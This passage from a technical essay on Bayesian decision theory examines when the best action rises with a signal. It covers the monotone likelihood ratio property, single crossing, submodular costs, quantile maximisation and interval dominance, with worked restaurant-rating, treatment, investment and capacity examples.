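Zeros in the table need care because R(x) is undefined for a state that cannot produce the lower signal, y. (States with a prior of zero, and states that can produce neither signal, can be dropped.) Because MLR holds for every pair of states, a state that can produce y′ but not y lies above all the states that can produce y. If the higher action is worthwhile at y, then d(x) ≤ 0 in at least one state that can produce y, and we take the lowest such state as x₀. The states that become possible only at y′ lie above x₀, so d(x) ≤ 0 in them too, and including them cannot raise D(y′).

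The higher signal may also rule out x₀. In that case R(x₀) = 0 and the inequality gives only D(y′) ≤ 0, even if the higher action was strictly better at y. The second half of single crossing gives D(y′) < 0 whenever D(y) < 0. If D(y) < 0, the higher action has a strictly lower cost in some state that can produce y. If that state can also produce y′, it contributes a negative term to a sum with no positive ones. If y′ rules it out, then by MLR every state still possible lies above it, and the higher action has a strictly lower cost in all of them.

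This half of the definition is needed because the extra cost of a higher rating can return to zero. Suppose every wrong rating costs 1, however wrong it is, and only ratings 1 and 2 are available. From the worst state to the best, the extra cost of rating 2 over rating 1 is +1, −1 and 0. If the signal reveals the state exactly, the decision maker rates a fair restaurant 2. At a good restaurant the two ratings tie, so her rating falls back to 1 if she breaks ties downward. In the restaurant reports, every likelihood is positive, so R(x₀) is positive too, and these costs don't cause this problem.

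### What submodular costs add

Submodular costs allow a shorter proof, which Krishnamurthy and Hoiles use. With such costs, the extra cost of a higher action never increases with the state. Under MLR, the belief after a higher signal first-order dominates the belief after a lower one, so the expected extra cost of a higher action never increases with the signal.

This conclusion is stronger because it concerns the size of the extra cost as well as its sign. Under squared error, the expected extra cost of rating 2 over rating 1 is 0.56, −0.33, −1.67 and −2.56 for zero to three favourable reports, so each favourable report strengthens the case for rating 2. When a two-step error costs 1.05, the expected extra costs are 0.60, 0.005, −0.35 and −0.22. The sign still changes only once, but the third favourable report weakens the case for rating 2.

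Submodular costs also guarantee that a belief that first-order dominates another leads to an action at least as high, but single crossing alone does not. For example, if a two-step error still costs 1.05 and only ratings 1 and 2 are allowed, a decision maker who gives probability 0.4 to "poor" and 0.6 to "fair" expects to lose 0.6 with rating 1 and 0.4 with rating 2, so she chooses 2. If the 0.6 moves from "fair" to "good", the new belief dominates the old one, but the expected losses become 0.63 and 1, so she chooses 1. A higher signal cannot cause this change of belief under MLR, because the odds of "fair" against "poor" have fallen.

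### A more favourable prior

The same proof shows how the best action depends on the prior. Fix the signal y, and compare a prior π with another prior π′ that is higher in the likelihood ratio order, so that π′(x)/π(x) never falls as the state rises. Put this ratio in place of R(x). The likelihoods B(x,y) now appear only as common weights, and the argument gives

extra weighted cost under π′ ≤ R(x₀) × extra weighted cost under π.

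So for a fixed signal, single crossing alone makes the best action rise with the prior. MLR is unnecessary here because we are not comparing different signals.

Suppose a second diner hears the same three reports about the restaurant but starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for "poor", "fair" and "good". These are 0.3, 0.6 and 2.1 times the equal priors. The ratios rise with quality, so her prior is higher in the likelihood ratio order. Under squared error, her posterior means are 1.44, 2.16, 2.73 and 2.93 when zero, one, two and three of the reports are favourable, and her best ratings are 1, 2, 3 and 3. With equal priors, the best ratings were 1, 2, 2 and 3.

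The three-signal example, in which signal 2 was better news than signal 3, shows that this works without MLR. With equal priors, the best actions were low, high, low. If the decision maker instead gives the high state a prior probability of 2/3, the likelihood ratios of 0.2, 4 and 1.25 become posterior odds of 0.4, 8 and 2.5. Acting high requires odds above 2, so her best actions are now low, high, high. The action at each signal is at least as high as it was with equal priors, even though the equal-prior action fell from signal 2 to signal 3.

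First-order dominance between the priors does not guarantee that the best action rises, even with submodular costs, because Bayes' rule can reverse the dominance. This happened to the two guidebook readers once they learned that the restaurant was not poor. Under squared error, the best rating is then 2 for the reader with the recommendation and 3 for the reader without it, even though the reader with the recommendation started with the dominating belief.

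### The theorem for online ratings and its misprint

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles apply both results to online ratings, where each person forms her prior from the ratings already posted. Their theorem has two parts:

1. If the table of signal probabilities is TP2 and the costs are submodular, her rating never falls as her private impression improves, whatever her prior.
2. If the costs are submodular, her rating never falls as her prior rises in the likelihood ratio order, whatever her impression.

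The second part implies that if other people's ratings raise her prior in this order, she will not rate the same meal lower than she would have otherwise.

The theorem is correct for submodular costs, but the inequality that Krishnamurthy and Hoiles print for submodularity has the wrong sign. It reads

c(x,a+1) − c(x,a) ≤ c(x+1,a+1) − c(x+1,a),

which makes the extra cost of the higher rating grow as the restaurant gets better. The correct inequality is the reverse, as in the definition above. Squared error, for which the result plainly holds, violates the printed version, since the extra cost of rating 2 over rating 1 falls from +1 to −1 between "poor" and "fair". Costs that do satisfy it can turn the conclusion upside down. Let a matching rating cost 2 and a mismatched one nothing, with two states and two ratings. The printed inequality holds, and the best policy is to praise bad restaurants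 and criticise good ones.

The rest of the paper uses the correct sign. In the appendix proof, the vector of extra costs has "decreasing elements". The single-crossing condition that follows the theorem says that if the higher of two neighbouring ratings has at least as high a cost as the lower one at some signal, it also does at the signal below. When Krishnamurthy and Hoiles fit the model to an experiment in which people judged which of two sets of circles was larger on average, they obtain a cost of 0 for a correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so the extra cost of the higher answer is +2 in the lower state and −2 in the higher one. Their simulations use absolute error, which is also submodular. However, the 2018 chapter by Krishnamurthy and Hoiles repeats the misprint when it restates the theorem. They also explain the condition in words there, saying that if the higher rating is more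 accurate in one state, it is more accurate in the next state up. This explanation has the right direction, but it describes single crossing, not the stronger condition of submodularity.

Krishnamurthy's earlier paper, *Quickest Detection with Social Learning* (2010), has the sign right throughout. It studies a sequence of agents who watch for a change in a process. Each agent acts on a private observation and the actions of earlier agents. There are two actions, and Krishnamurthy assumes that action 2 costs more than action 1 in state 1 and less in state 2, so the extra cost of action 2 falls from state 1 to state 2. He proves both parts of the theorem in this setting, whereas the appendix of the paper on ratings proves only the part about the signal. Because the state can change between agents, he also has to assume that the table of transition probabilities is TP2, which ensures that a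 higher belief today leads to a higher belief tomorrow.

Krishnamurthy needs the result because an observer who wants to learn from an agent's action has to know which action the agent assigns to each signal. With two actions and Y possible signals, there are 2^Y possible assignments. Under these conditions the best rule has a single cutpoint, which leaves at most Y + 1.

### A treatment that helps only the middle state

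Suppose a disease is mild, moderate or severe, with equal prior probabilities. A treatment helps only moderate cases, because mild ones recover anyway and severe ones do not respond to it. The extra cost of treating is +1, −2 and +1 respectively, the same as the guidebook editor's extra cost of a visit. The doctor runs three tests, each with the same probabilities of being positive as a restaurant report had of being favourable. Leaving out the common prior, the extra weighted cost of treatment is therefore +0.270 after zero or three positive tests and −0.270 after one or two, so her best decision is to treat only after one or two positive tests.

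From two positive tests to three, the likelihood ratios R for the three states are 1/12, 1/3 and 4/3. If we take "moderate" as x₀, the proof breaks down at "severe", where the product d(x)[R(x) − R(x₀)] is positive: 1 × (4/3 − 1/3) = 1. If the inequality held, the extra cost after three positive tests would be at most 1/3 × (−0.270) = −0.090, but it is +0.270.

Reordering the states does not help. If we list them as mild, severe, moderate, the extra costs become +1, +1 and −2, which satisfy single crossing. But the signal then fails MLR, however we order the four test results. MLR would require the likelihood ratios of moderate to mild and of moderate to severe to rise together, but more positive tests raise the first and lower the second. The costs and the signal have to meet their conditions under the same order of states.

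Still, the doctor's rule does not fall in every population. If the prior probabilities are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, severe cases are so rare that a patient with three positive tests most likely has a moderate case. Her best decision is then no after zero positive tests and yes after one, two or three.

### From sign changes to comparative statics

The oldest form of the central result is a set of lemmas that Karlin and Rubin proved on what they called the sign-diminishing properties of densities with MLR. If d(x) changes sign once as the state rises, its weighted sum D(y) changes sign at most once as the signal rises, and in the same direction. The treatment's extra cost changes sign twice, and so does its weighted sum. Karlin and Rubin noted that further extensions relax the conditions on the losses by strengthening those on the densities.

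They also concluded, without using a prior, that the monotone rules form an essentially complete class when there are finitely many actions. For any decision rule, there is a monotone one whose expected loss is no higher in any state. Someone who accepts the conditions on the signal and the losses can therefore consider only monotone rules even if, like Lehmann, she doubts the prior is known.

In a separate line of work on optimisation in general, Topkis (1978), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, gave conditions under which the solutions of a family of problems rise with a parameter. A lattice is a set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, such as the possible combinations of doses of two drugs. An ordered list of actions is the simplest case. When the costs are submodular and the signal has MLR, the expected cost is submodular in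 the action and the signal, so his approach applies with the signal as the parameter.

It does not cover the case in which a two-step error costs 1.05, because the expected extra cost there rose back from −0.35 to −0.22, but the theorem of Shannon and Milgrom does. For a single ordered action, their condition is that the objective satisfies single crossing in the action and the parameter, which depends only on the sign of the extra cost. When an action has several components, they also require quasisupermodularity, a condition on how the components interact. Amir and Rietzke later showed that the objectives themselves need not be quasisupermodular when we compare only two sets of solutions, such as those of a monopolist and a social planner.

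The theorem of Shannon and Milgrom starts with an objective that already depends on the signal. In a Bayesian problem, the costs depend on the state, and the signal matters only through the belief. Applying the theorem therefore requires single crossing in the signal, which MLR lets us derive from single crossing in the state. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, states the combined result for finite sets of states and actions and credits it to Athey, who also examines how far each condition can be relaxed in *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*.

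The step is needed because single crossing can disappear when functions are added. Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, give the example of sin(s) + 2, which is always positive, and −2, which is always negative. Their sum, sin(s), changes sign repeatedly. Quah and Strulovici proved that every weighted sum of two single-crossing functions is single-crossing exactly when the functions satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity. For payoffs, this means that wherever one function is positive and the other negative, the ratio of the negative one's size to the positive one's never grows as the parameter rises.

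Their condition gives a second way to see why MLR works. Each state x contributes the term −d(x)B(x,y)π(x) to the advantage of the higher action, and this term keeps its sign as the signal y changes. Under single crossing, the states with negative terms lie below those with positive terms. The size of a negative term relative to a positive one is therefore a positive constant times the likelihood of y in a lower state divided by its likelihood in a higher state. Under MLR, this likelihood ratio never grows as the signal rises.

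## In what sense is the result ordinal?

A property is ordinal if it still holds after any strictly increasing rescaling of some quantity, so calling monotone choice ordinal requires saying which quantity is rescaled. It could be the expected cost of each action, the costs in each state, or the signal. People also call a decision ordinal when it depends only on the category a reading falls into, such as "high" or "low". These four claims have different proofs, and one of them does not involve signals.

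### Rescaling the expected cost

As we saw at the start, applying a strictly increasing function φ to the expected costs leaves the best action unchanged, and Krishnamurthy and Hoiles call a rising best action ordinal for this reason. (They allow any monotone φ, but a decreasing one would make the dearest action look cheapest, and one with flat stretches could create ties.)

The argument works for any minimisation, whether or not the minimiser rises with the signal. The guidebook editor's best actions were 1, 2, 2, 1, and they stay the same if we double or square her weighted losses. So this invariance can't explain why some rules rise and others fall. We also can't use it to predict the choices of a decision maker with different costs. If we square the costs before averaging them over the states, the new expected costs are generally not a function of the old ones, and the best action can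 change.

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles also call their single-crossing condition ordinal. It requires that if the expected extra cost of a higher rating is negative at one signal, it is also negative at every higher signal. They claim that applying any monotone function φ to the cost difference gives an equivalent condition, but this holds only if φ preserves the sign of the difference.

For example, suppose φ adds 0.3. When a two-step error costs 1.05, the expected extra costs of rating 2 over rating 1 are 0.60, 0.005, −0.35 and −0.22 for zero to three favourable reports. These satisfy the condition. Adding 0.3 gives 0.90, 0.305, −0.05 and 0.08, which violate it because a positive number follows a negative one. The addition amounts to a fee of 0.3 for giving rating 2. If only ratings 1 and 2 are available, the diner's best ratings are 1, 1, 2, 2 without the fee and 1, 1, 2, 1 with it. Krishnamurthy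 and Hoiles's 2018 chapter keeps the argument about the minimiser but omits the one about the difference.

Submodular costs stay submodular when fees are attached to the actions. A fee adds the same amount to the extra cost of a higher action in every state, so if the extra cost never increased with the state before, it doesn't afterwards. Conversely, if the extra cost of some higher action is larger in a higher state than in a lower one, some fee or subsidy makes it negative in the lower state and positive in the higher one, which violates single crossing. Submodular costs are therefore exactly the costs that satisfy single crossing whatever the fees. Whether costs have this property depends on the sizes of the cost differences, so Bhatt calls increasing differences, the payoff version of submodularity, a cardinal property, and single crossing its ordinal generalisation.

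### Rescaling the costs in each state

If we replace each cost c(x,a) by φₓ(c(x,a)), where φₓ is strictly increasing and may differ between states, the ranking of actions by cost in each state stays the same, including any ties. Single crossing depends only on these rankings, so it still holds. By the central theorem, if the signal has the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLR), the best action still rises with the signal for every prior. All we need to know about the costs to apply the theorem is how the decision maker would rank the actions if she knew the state.

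This claim says much more than the one about expected costs, because the rescaling comes before the averaging and can change the best action. In the restaurant problem, for example, cutting the loss from a two-step error from 4 to 1.05 keeps the order of the losses. The weighted costs, again without the common prior of 1/3, become:

| Favourable reports | Sum for rating 1 | Sum for rating 2 | Sum for rating 3 | Best rating | Best rating under squared error |
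|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.520 | 0.663 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.778 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.480 | 0.476 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.520 | 0.133 | 3 | 3 |

These costs satisfy single crossing without being submodular, and the ratings still never fall as the signal rises. Rating 2 is no longer chosen because its advantage was avoiding two-step errors, which now cost barely more than one-step errors.

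We can find the best ratings for every two-step loss L greater than 1. After one favourable report, rating 1 beats rating 2 if 0.375 + 0.096L is less than 0.480, which means L is below about 1.09. After no favourable reports, it beats rating 2 if 0.125 + 0.008L is less than 0.520, which means L is below about 49.4. The best ratings are 1, 1, 3, 3 for L up to about 1.09, then 1, 2, 2, 3 for L up to about 49.4, and 2 at every signal for larger L. None of the 66 rules in which the rating falls somewhere as favourable reports increase is ever the only best rule.

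Multiplying all the costs in state x by a positive number k has the same effect on the weighted costs as multiplying the prior probability of x by k. For example, if errors matter twice as much at a fair restaurant as at a poor one, and seven times as much at a good one, a diner with equal priors chooses like the earlier diner with priors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, whose ratings were 1, 2, 3, 3. A theorem that holds for every prior therefore also holds when the costs in each state are multiplied by a different positive number. Single crossing extends the theorem to nonlinear rescalings.

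If the outcomes are sums of money, a utility function that increases with money is a strictly increasing rescaling that is the same in every state. So if the actions satisfy single crossing in money and the signal has MLR, the best action rises with the signal for every expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money to less, whether she is risk-averse or risk-seeking.

The rescaling may differ between states but not between actions, since a fee on one action can destroy single crossing. Bhatt notes that increasing differences treats actions and states symmetrically, but single crossing does not. Single crossing compares two actions in the same state and does not require comparing an action's payoffs across states.

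### Relabelling the signal

Suppose we give each signal y a new label g(y), where g is strictly increasing. The new label has the same probability in each state as the old one, so the likelihood ratios and their order stay the same, and MLR still holds. If the rule switched to a higher action at y, it now switches at g(y). A diner who records the percentage of favourable reports instead of their number has signals of 0, 33, 67 and 100, and under squared error her cutpoints are 33 and 100 instead of 1 and 3.

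Only the labels of these cutpoints have changed, and the same evidence still leads to the same rating. When we rescaled the costs, by contrast, the diner's rating after one favourable report changed from 2 to 1.

For a continuous signal, relabelling divides the density by the slope of g. The slope is the same in every state, so it cancels from the likelihood ratio. A normal reading with a known variance has MLR, so its exponential does too. But the exponential is not the state plus independent noise, so Lehmann's test for log-concave noise does not apply to it directly. An analyst whose signal lacks that form should try other scales before ruling out MLR.

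We can also relabel the states and the actions, since neither MLR nor single crossing uses the distance between them. But we have to keep the costs fixed. If we relabel a good restaurant from state 3 to state 10 and recalculate the squared errors, we change the costs as well as the label.

### Sorting signals into intervals

Under a monotone rule, if two signals lead to the same action, every signal between them also leads to that action. The signals that lead to a given action therefore form an interval, and the decision maker only needs to know which interval her signal is in. The editor's rule doesn't have this property, because she leaves the restaurant alone after zero or three favourable reports but not after one or two.

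Krishnamurthy and Hoiles seem to have this sense in mind when they say that people make ordinal decisions. Their examples are a diner who classes a meal as expensive whether it costs $200 or $205, and the agencies that grade borrowers AAA, AA or A. This property holds for any monotone rule, including one that someone follows out of habit without using probabilities. Their argument about the minimiser does not establish it.

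For a Bayesian, the intervals also depend on the loss function and the prior. One and two favourable reports belong to the same interval under squared-error loss, but to different intervals when the loss from a two-step error is 1.05. So a diner who sorts the reports into "none", "mixed" and "unanimous" for the first problem, and remembers only the category, discards information she needs for the second. Two nearly equal readings can also lie on opposite sides of a cutpoint. For example, a diner whose limit is $202 treats meals at $200 and $205 differently.

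### What depends on magnitudes

The order of the costs does not determine the cutpoints, the expected loss or the value of the information, which is the reduction in expected loss from seeing the signal before choosing. In the restaurant problem, the best choice without any reports is rating 2 for each of these three costs:

| Cost of a two-step error | Best ratings | Expected loss without reports | Expected loss with reports | Value of the reports |
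|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0.667 | 0.406 | 0.261 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.667 | 0.425 | 0.242 |
| 50 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

Values here are measured in units of the cost of a one-step error. A different unit would change the positive values but not a value of zero. The three reports are worth nothing to a diner for whom a two-step error costs 50, although she ranks the errors exactly as the other diners do. The order of the costs guarantees that her rating never falls, but it doesn't determine whether her rating ever rises.

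### Order-preserving changes that lower the choice

When we replaced 4 by 1.05, the rating fell after one favourable report and rose after two. Other changes in payoffs move the choice in the same direction at every signal. Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*, looks for changes that lower a risk-averse person's choice whatever her belief and however strong her risk aversion. He assumes that every action pays more money in higher states, that no action is better than another in every state, and that the actions satisfy single crossing. The change must preserve the ranking of the actions in each state and the ranking of the states under each action.

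Take two actions. The lower one, a, pays more in low states, and the higher one, b, pays more in high states. Whitmeyer proves that the change lowers the choice for every belief and every increasing, concave utility function exactly when

- b pays no more than before in the low states,
- a pays no less than before in the high states, and
- the advantage of a in any low state grows by at least as large a factor as the advantage of b in any high state.

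The comparison of growth factors does not count an increase in a's payoff in the low state or a decrease in b's payoff in the high state. The result holds for every belief, and therefore after every signal, so the cutpoint between the two actions cannot move down.

Suppose an investor divides her wealth between a safe asset with zero return and a risky one. If every possible gain on the risky asset doubles and every possible loss triples, she will never invest more in it. But adding the same sum to every payoff has no guaranteed effect, because it makes her richer and may change her willingness to take risks.

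With more than two actions, it is sufficient for each pair to meet these conditions. Whitmeyer also derives a slightly weaker necessary condition. For any two states, it applies to the actions that no other action beats or matches in both. All of these except the lowest must have payoffs no higher than before in the lower state, and all except the highest must have payoffs no lower than before in the higher state.

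Whitmeyer applies this condition to insurance and concludes that demand for cover is certain to rise exactly when the price per unit falls or stays the same and the possible loss grows or stays the same. This is correct for a choice between full cover and none, but it can fail when partial cover is available. Suppose a person has a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 and can buy cover of 0, 50 or 100 at a price of 0.5 per unit. Each unit she loses beyond 72 hurts a hundred times as much as a unit below it. Her expected harm is 50 with full cover, 59.7 with half cover and 287.2 with none, so she buys full cover. If the price falls to 0.4, the figures are 40, 25 and 287.2, and she switches to half cover, because her total loss with half cover after an accident has fallen from 75 to 70, which is below 72. Whitmeyer's necessary condition is not met here, so a rise in demand is not guaranteed. The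 condition requires that half cover leave her with no more money after an accident than it did before the change.

### Choosing by a quantile

Expected cost depends on magnitudes because it is an average. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proposed judging each action by a quantile of its payoff instead. The τ-quantile is the lowest payoff t for which the chance of receiving t or less is at least τ, so τ = 0.5 gives the median. If we apply a strictly increasing function m to all payoffs, each quantile q becomes m(q), so the action with the highest quantile still has the highest. By contrast, only cardinal transformations, which multiply utility by a positive constant or add a constant to it, preserve a ranking by expected utility (*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, 2023).

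Few criteria other than quantiles are fully ordinal. Chambers (2009), in *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions*, characterised quantiles by three conditions. Rescaling the outcomes must rescale the value of a distribution in the same way, a distribution that first-order dominates another must have at least as high a value, and the value must satisfy a technical continuity condition. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, started from choices instead of distributions and gave axioms under which people act as if they had subjective probabilities and maximised a fixed quantile τ. Someone with τ = 0 judges each action by its worst possible outcome, and someone with τ = 1 judges it by its best.

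Rostek's main argument for quantiles concerns outcomes that have an order but no natural distances, such as school grades or online ratings. To calculate expected utility, we have to assign numbers to these categories, and the predicted choice may depend on the numbers we pick. In the restaurant example, the direction of the ratings is the same under any order-preserving scale, but we can't find the cutpoints without deciding how much worse a two-step error is than a one-step error.

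Choice by a quantile also rises with the signal under simple conditions. Suppose that under every action, the payoff never falls as the state rises, and let q(y) be the τ-quantile of the state after signal y. The state is at or below q(y) with probability at least τ, so the payoff is no higher than the payoff in state q(y) with probability at least τ. A lower payoff can occur only in states below q(y), which together have probability less than τ. The τ-quantile of the payoff is therefore the payoff in state q(y) for every action, so the decision maker chooses as if she knew that the state was q(y).

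If the belief after a higher signal first-order dominates the belief after a lower one, q(y) never falls as y rises. Single crossing then implies that the best action never falls either. First-order dominance was not enough under single crossing for a decision maker who minimised expected cost, so for a given prior this criterion needs a weaker condition on the signal. But to get the result for every prior, we need MLR again, because by Milgrom's theorem first-order dominance holds for every prior only under MLR.

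Suppose an investor hears the three restaurant reports, again with equal priors, and buys a small, medium or large stake (actions 1, 2 and 3) with these payoffs:

| Stake | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Large | −4 | 3 | 10 |

The payoffs rise with quality in every row and satisfy single crossing. The median state after zero, one, two and three favourable reports is poor, fair, fair and good respectively, so an investor who maximises the median payoff chooses 1, 2, 2, 3. One who maximises the expected payoff chooses 1, 2, 3, 3. Multiplying every negative payoff by 100 makes a large stake in a poor restaurant lose 400. This preserves the order of the payoffs, so the investor who maximises the median payoff makes the same choices. The investor who maximises the expected payoff now chooses 1, 2, 2, 2.

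A more cautious investor uses a lower quantile. With τ = 0.25 the choices are 1, 1, 2, 3, because after one favourable report there is still a 45 per cent chance that the restaurant is poor. The cutpoints depend on τ, the beliefs and the order of the payoffs, but not on the sizes of the payoffs.

The condition that payoffs rise with the state is essential. Suppose the lower of two actions pays 5, 1 and 6 in three states, and the higher one pays 0, 2 and 7. These payoffs satisfy single crossing. If the states have probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0, the median payoff is 1 for the lower action and 2 for the higher one, so the higher action is better. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25, the medians are 5 and 2, so the lower action is better, even though the new belief is higher in the likelihood ratio order.

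### The case against quantiles

Choice by a quantile does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. After three favourable reports, the median investor buys a large stake whether a poor restaurant would cost her 4 or 400. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) calls this property "locality", meaning that moving probability only among outcomes above the quantile, or only among outcomes below it, does not change the quantile's value.

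Locality also leaves many actions tied. In the ratings problem, after one favourable report, the median error is one step for all three ratings, so a diner who looks only at the median is indifferent among them. Manski recognised that such ties can occur even when one action's payoff distribution strictly dominates the other's. He proposes breaking ties by comparing further quantiles in a fixed sequence, but this doesn't affect choices where the first quantile already favours one action.

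Artzner and colleagues made a related objection in 1999 when they showed that value at risk, a quantile of losses that banks use to measure risk, can discourage diversification. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4 per cent chance of repaying nothing and otherwise repays in full. An investor who puts all her money into one loan has a 4 per cent chance of losing everything. Splitting it equally between the two cuts this chance to 0.16 per cent, but gives her a 7.84 per cent chance of losing at least half. With τ = 0.05 she prefers the single loan, because its quantile is full repayment and the quantile of the split is half repayment.

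Rostek accepts that people who care about the spread of outcomes should not choose by a quantile. She replies that spread is only one notion of risk, and that it has no meaning when the outcomes are categories without distances. Quantile maximisers have a consistent attitude to a different notion, downside risk. If the payoff distributions of two actions cross once, the riskier action puts more probability on outcomes below the crossing point, and people with a lower τ are more averse to that action. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) mentions the further advantage that a quantile always exists, while expected utility may not when extreme outcomes are too likely.

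With expected cost, committing to a rule in advance and waiting for the signal lead to the same choices. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026), which cites work by de Castro and Galvao, notes that quantiles are not additive and do not obey the law of iterated expectations. The two ways of choosing can therefore conflict when the objective is a quantile. Suppose two signals are equally likely. After the first, a median maximiser can take 1 for certain or a gamble that yields 10 with probability 0.4. After the second, she has no choice and receives 10 with probability 0.7. If she waits and sees the first signal, she takes the 1. If she commits in advance, she takes the gamble, because it raises her overall chance of receiving 10 from 0.35 to 0.55 and her median payoff from 1 to 10.

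Rostek's reply is convincing for grades and ratings, where nobody can say how much worse one category is than another. It is weaker for money, because τ determines how likely a bad state must be before it affects the choice, but the size of the loss in that state makes no difference. With τ = 0.01, the investor buys a small stake even after three favourable reports, because there is a 1.2 per cent chance that the restaurant is poor. She would still buy the small stake if the large one paid only 0.1 less than it at a poor restaurant and 7 more at a good one.

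## Can the conditions be weakened, and do they hold for other ways of choosing?

The central theorem requires a signal with the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLR) and costs that satisfy single crossing. But some decision rules rise with the signal even when one of these conditions fails. For example, when severe cases were rare, the doctor's decision rose with the number of positive tests, although her costs violated single crossing. This raises the questions of what exactly the two conditions are necessary for and whether weaker ones would be enough.

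### What Athey proved about the two conditions

In *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* and the 2002 article that followed, Athey showed that single crossing and MLR are a minimal pair of sufficient conditions. If the costs violate single crossing, the best action fails to rise for some signal that satisfies MLR, and if the signal violates MLR, the best action fails to rise for some costs that satisfy single crossing.

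When the costs violate single crossing, the proof relies on varying the available actions as well as the signal. Suppose a higher action is better than a lower one in some state but worse in a higher state. A signal that reveals the state has MLR, and if someone who receives it can choose only between those two actions, her choice falls when she learns that the higher state is true. If she had more actions available, she might never choose either of those two, and the violation would not make her choice fall.

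When the signal violates MLR, we can keep the signal and the prior fixed and look for costs that make the best action fall as the signal rises. The guidebook that recommended poor, fair and good restaurants with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 violates MLR, because a recommendation lowers the odds of good against fair. Suppose the higher of two actions costs an extra +0.05, +1 and −1 in the three states, which satisfies single crossing. With equal priors, and omitting the common factor of 1/3, the extra weighted cost is 0.045 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.055 without a recommendation and 0.005 + 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.105 with one. The reader therefore takes the higher action only if the guidebook doesn't recommend the restaurant.

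Her belief after a recommendation first-order dominates her belief without one, so this fall could not have happened with submodular costs. We need MLR rather than a weaker condition only because we want the result to hold for every cost function with single crossing, or for every prior.

A particular problem can be monotone even when both conditions fail. Suppose the guidebook editor, whose extra cost of a visit was +1, −2 and +1, relies on this same guidebook's recommendation. Her extra weighted cost is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.5 = +0.6 without a recommendation and 0.1 − 1.2 + 0.5 = −0.6 with one, so she sends a reviewer only to recommended restaurants. Whether her rule rises depends only on the signs of these two numbers. Athey's result concerns what we can conclude when we know only one half of the problem.

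### A weaker condition for a fixed list of actions

If the decision maker always has the whole list of actions, single crossing demands more than we need. Quah and Strulovici, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, which they published in 2009, replaced it with a weaker condition. Take actions a < b and states x < x′, and suppose that in state x action b costs no more than any action from a to b. The costs satisfy interval dominance if, for all such cases,

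- c(x′,b) ≤ c(x′,a), and
- c(x′,b) < c(x′,a) whenever c(x,b) < c(x,a).

Single crossing has the same two conclusions, but they follow from comparing a and b alone. Under interval dominance, they follow only if b is also at least as good as every action between a and b. For a finite list of actions, Quah and Strulovici proved that interval dominance is necessary and sufficient for the best action to rise with the state in every unbroken stretch of the list, such as {1, 2, 3} or {2, 3}. The best action may not rise in a set with a gap, such as {1, 3}.

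One of their examples is a firm that chooses the capacity of a plant before it knows demand. With a price of 1 and a capacity cost of 0.2 per unit, let low demand be 2 units, which cost 0.3 each to produce, and high demand be 3 units, which cost 0.75 each because inputs are scarce. The profits are:

| Capacity | Profit if demand is low | Profit if demand is high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
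| 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

Capacity 4 earns more than capacity 1 when demand is low and less when demand is high, which violates single crossing. But capacity 4 is never the best of the four, so interval dominance doesn't restrict this pair. In each column, profit rises to a single peak and then falls, and the peak moves from capacity 2 when demand is low to capacity 3 when demand is high. Payoffs satisfy interval dominance whenever they rise strictly to a peak and fall strictly after it, and the peak never moves down as the state rises.

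If p is the probability of high demand, the firm chooses capacity 2 when p is below 0.8 and capacity 3 when it is above. If a regulator allowed only capacities 1 and 4, the firm would choose capacity 4 when p is below 0.5 and capacity 1 when it is above, so good news about demand would lead to a smaller plant.

Quah and Strulovici proved that if the signal has MLR and the costs satisfy interval dominance, the best action from the whole list rises with the signal for every prior. Their proof needs one more step than the proof for single crossing. Suppose that at signal y, action b has a weighted cost no higher than that of any action from a to b. Then, for any state t, the extra weighted costs of b over a sum to zero or less over the states from t upwards.

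To see why, suppose the sum were positive, so that a costs less than b in total over the states from t upwards. Let m be the cheapest action between a and b in state t. By interval dominance, m costs no more than a in t and every higher state, and no more than b in every lower state. Replacing b with m would therefore lower the total cost, which contradicts the choice of b.

Now move to a higher signal y′. As before, this multiplies each state's term by a likelihood ratio R(x) that never falls as the state rises. We can build R(x) up from its value in the lowest state by adding the successive increases. Each increase multiplies one of the sums from t upwards, none of which is positive, so

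D(y′) ≤ R(lowest state) × D(y),

where D is the extra weighted cost of b over a. If all the likelihoods are positive, an action that was worth taking over everything below it at y still beats the lower action at y′. The earlier proof gave the same inequality with R taken at the state where the extra cost first stops being positive.

The weaker condition on costs does not allow a weaker condition on the signal. Every cost function with single crossing also satisfies interval dominance, so the larger class still includes the costs for which the best action can fail to rise with the signal when MLR fails.

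Interval dominance also covers payoffs with several peaks. Suppose someone collects a stream of gains and losses until she chooses to stop. Quah and Strulovici showed that a lower discount rate never makes her stop earlier, however often the stream changes sign. This can fail if she may stop only at certain times. Suppose the stream is 1 − t at time t, and she can stop only at one date before t = 1 or one date after it. If she is indifferent between the two dates, a small fall in the discount rate makes her strictly prefer the earlier one, because the later losses now weigh more.

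### When the signal also changes the costs

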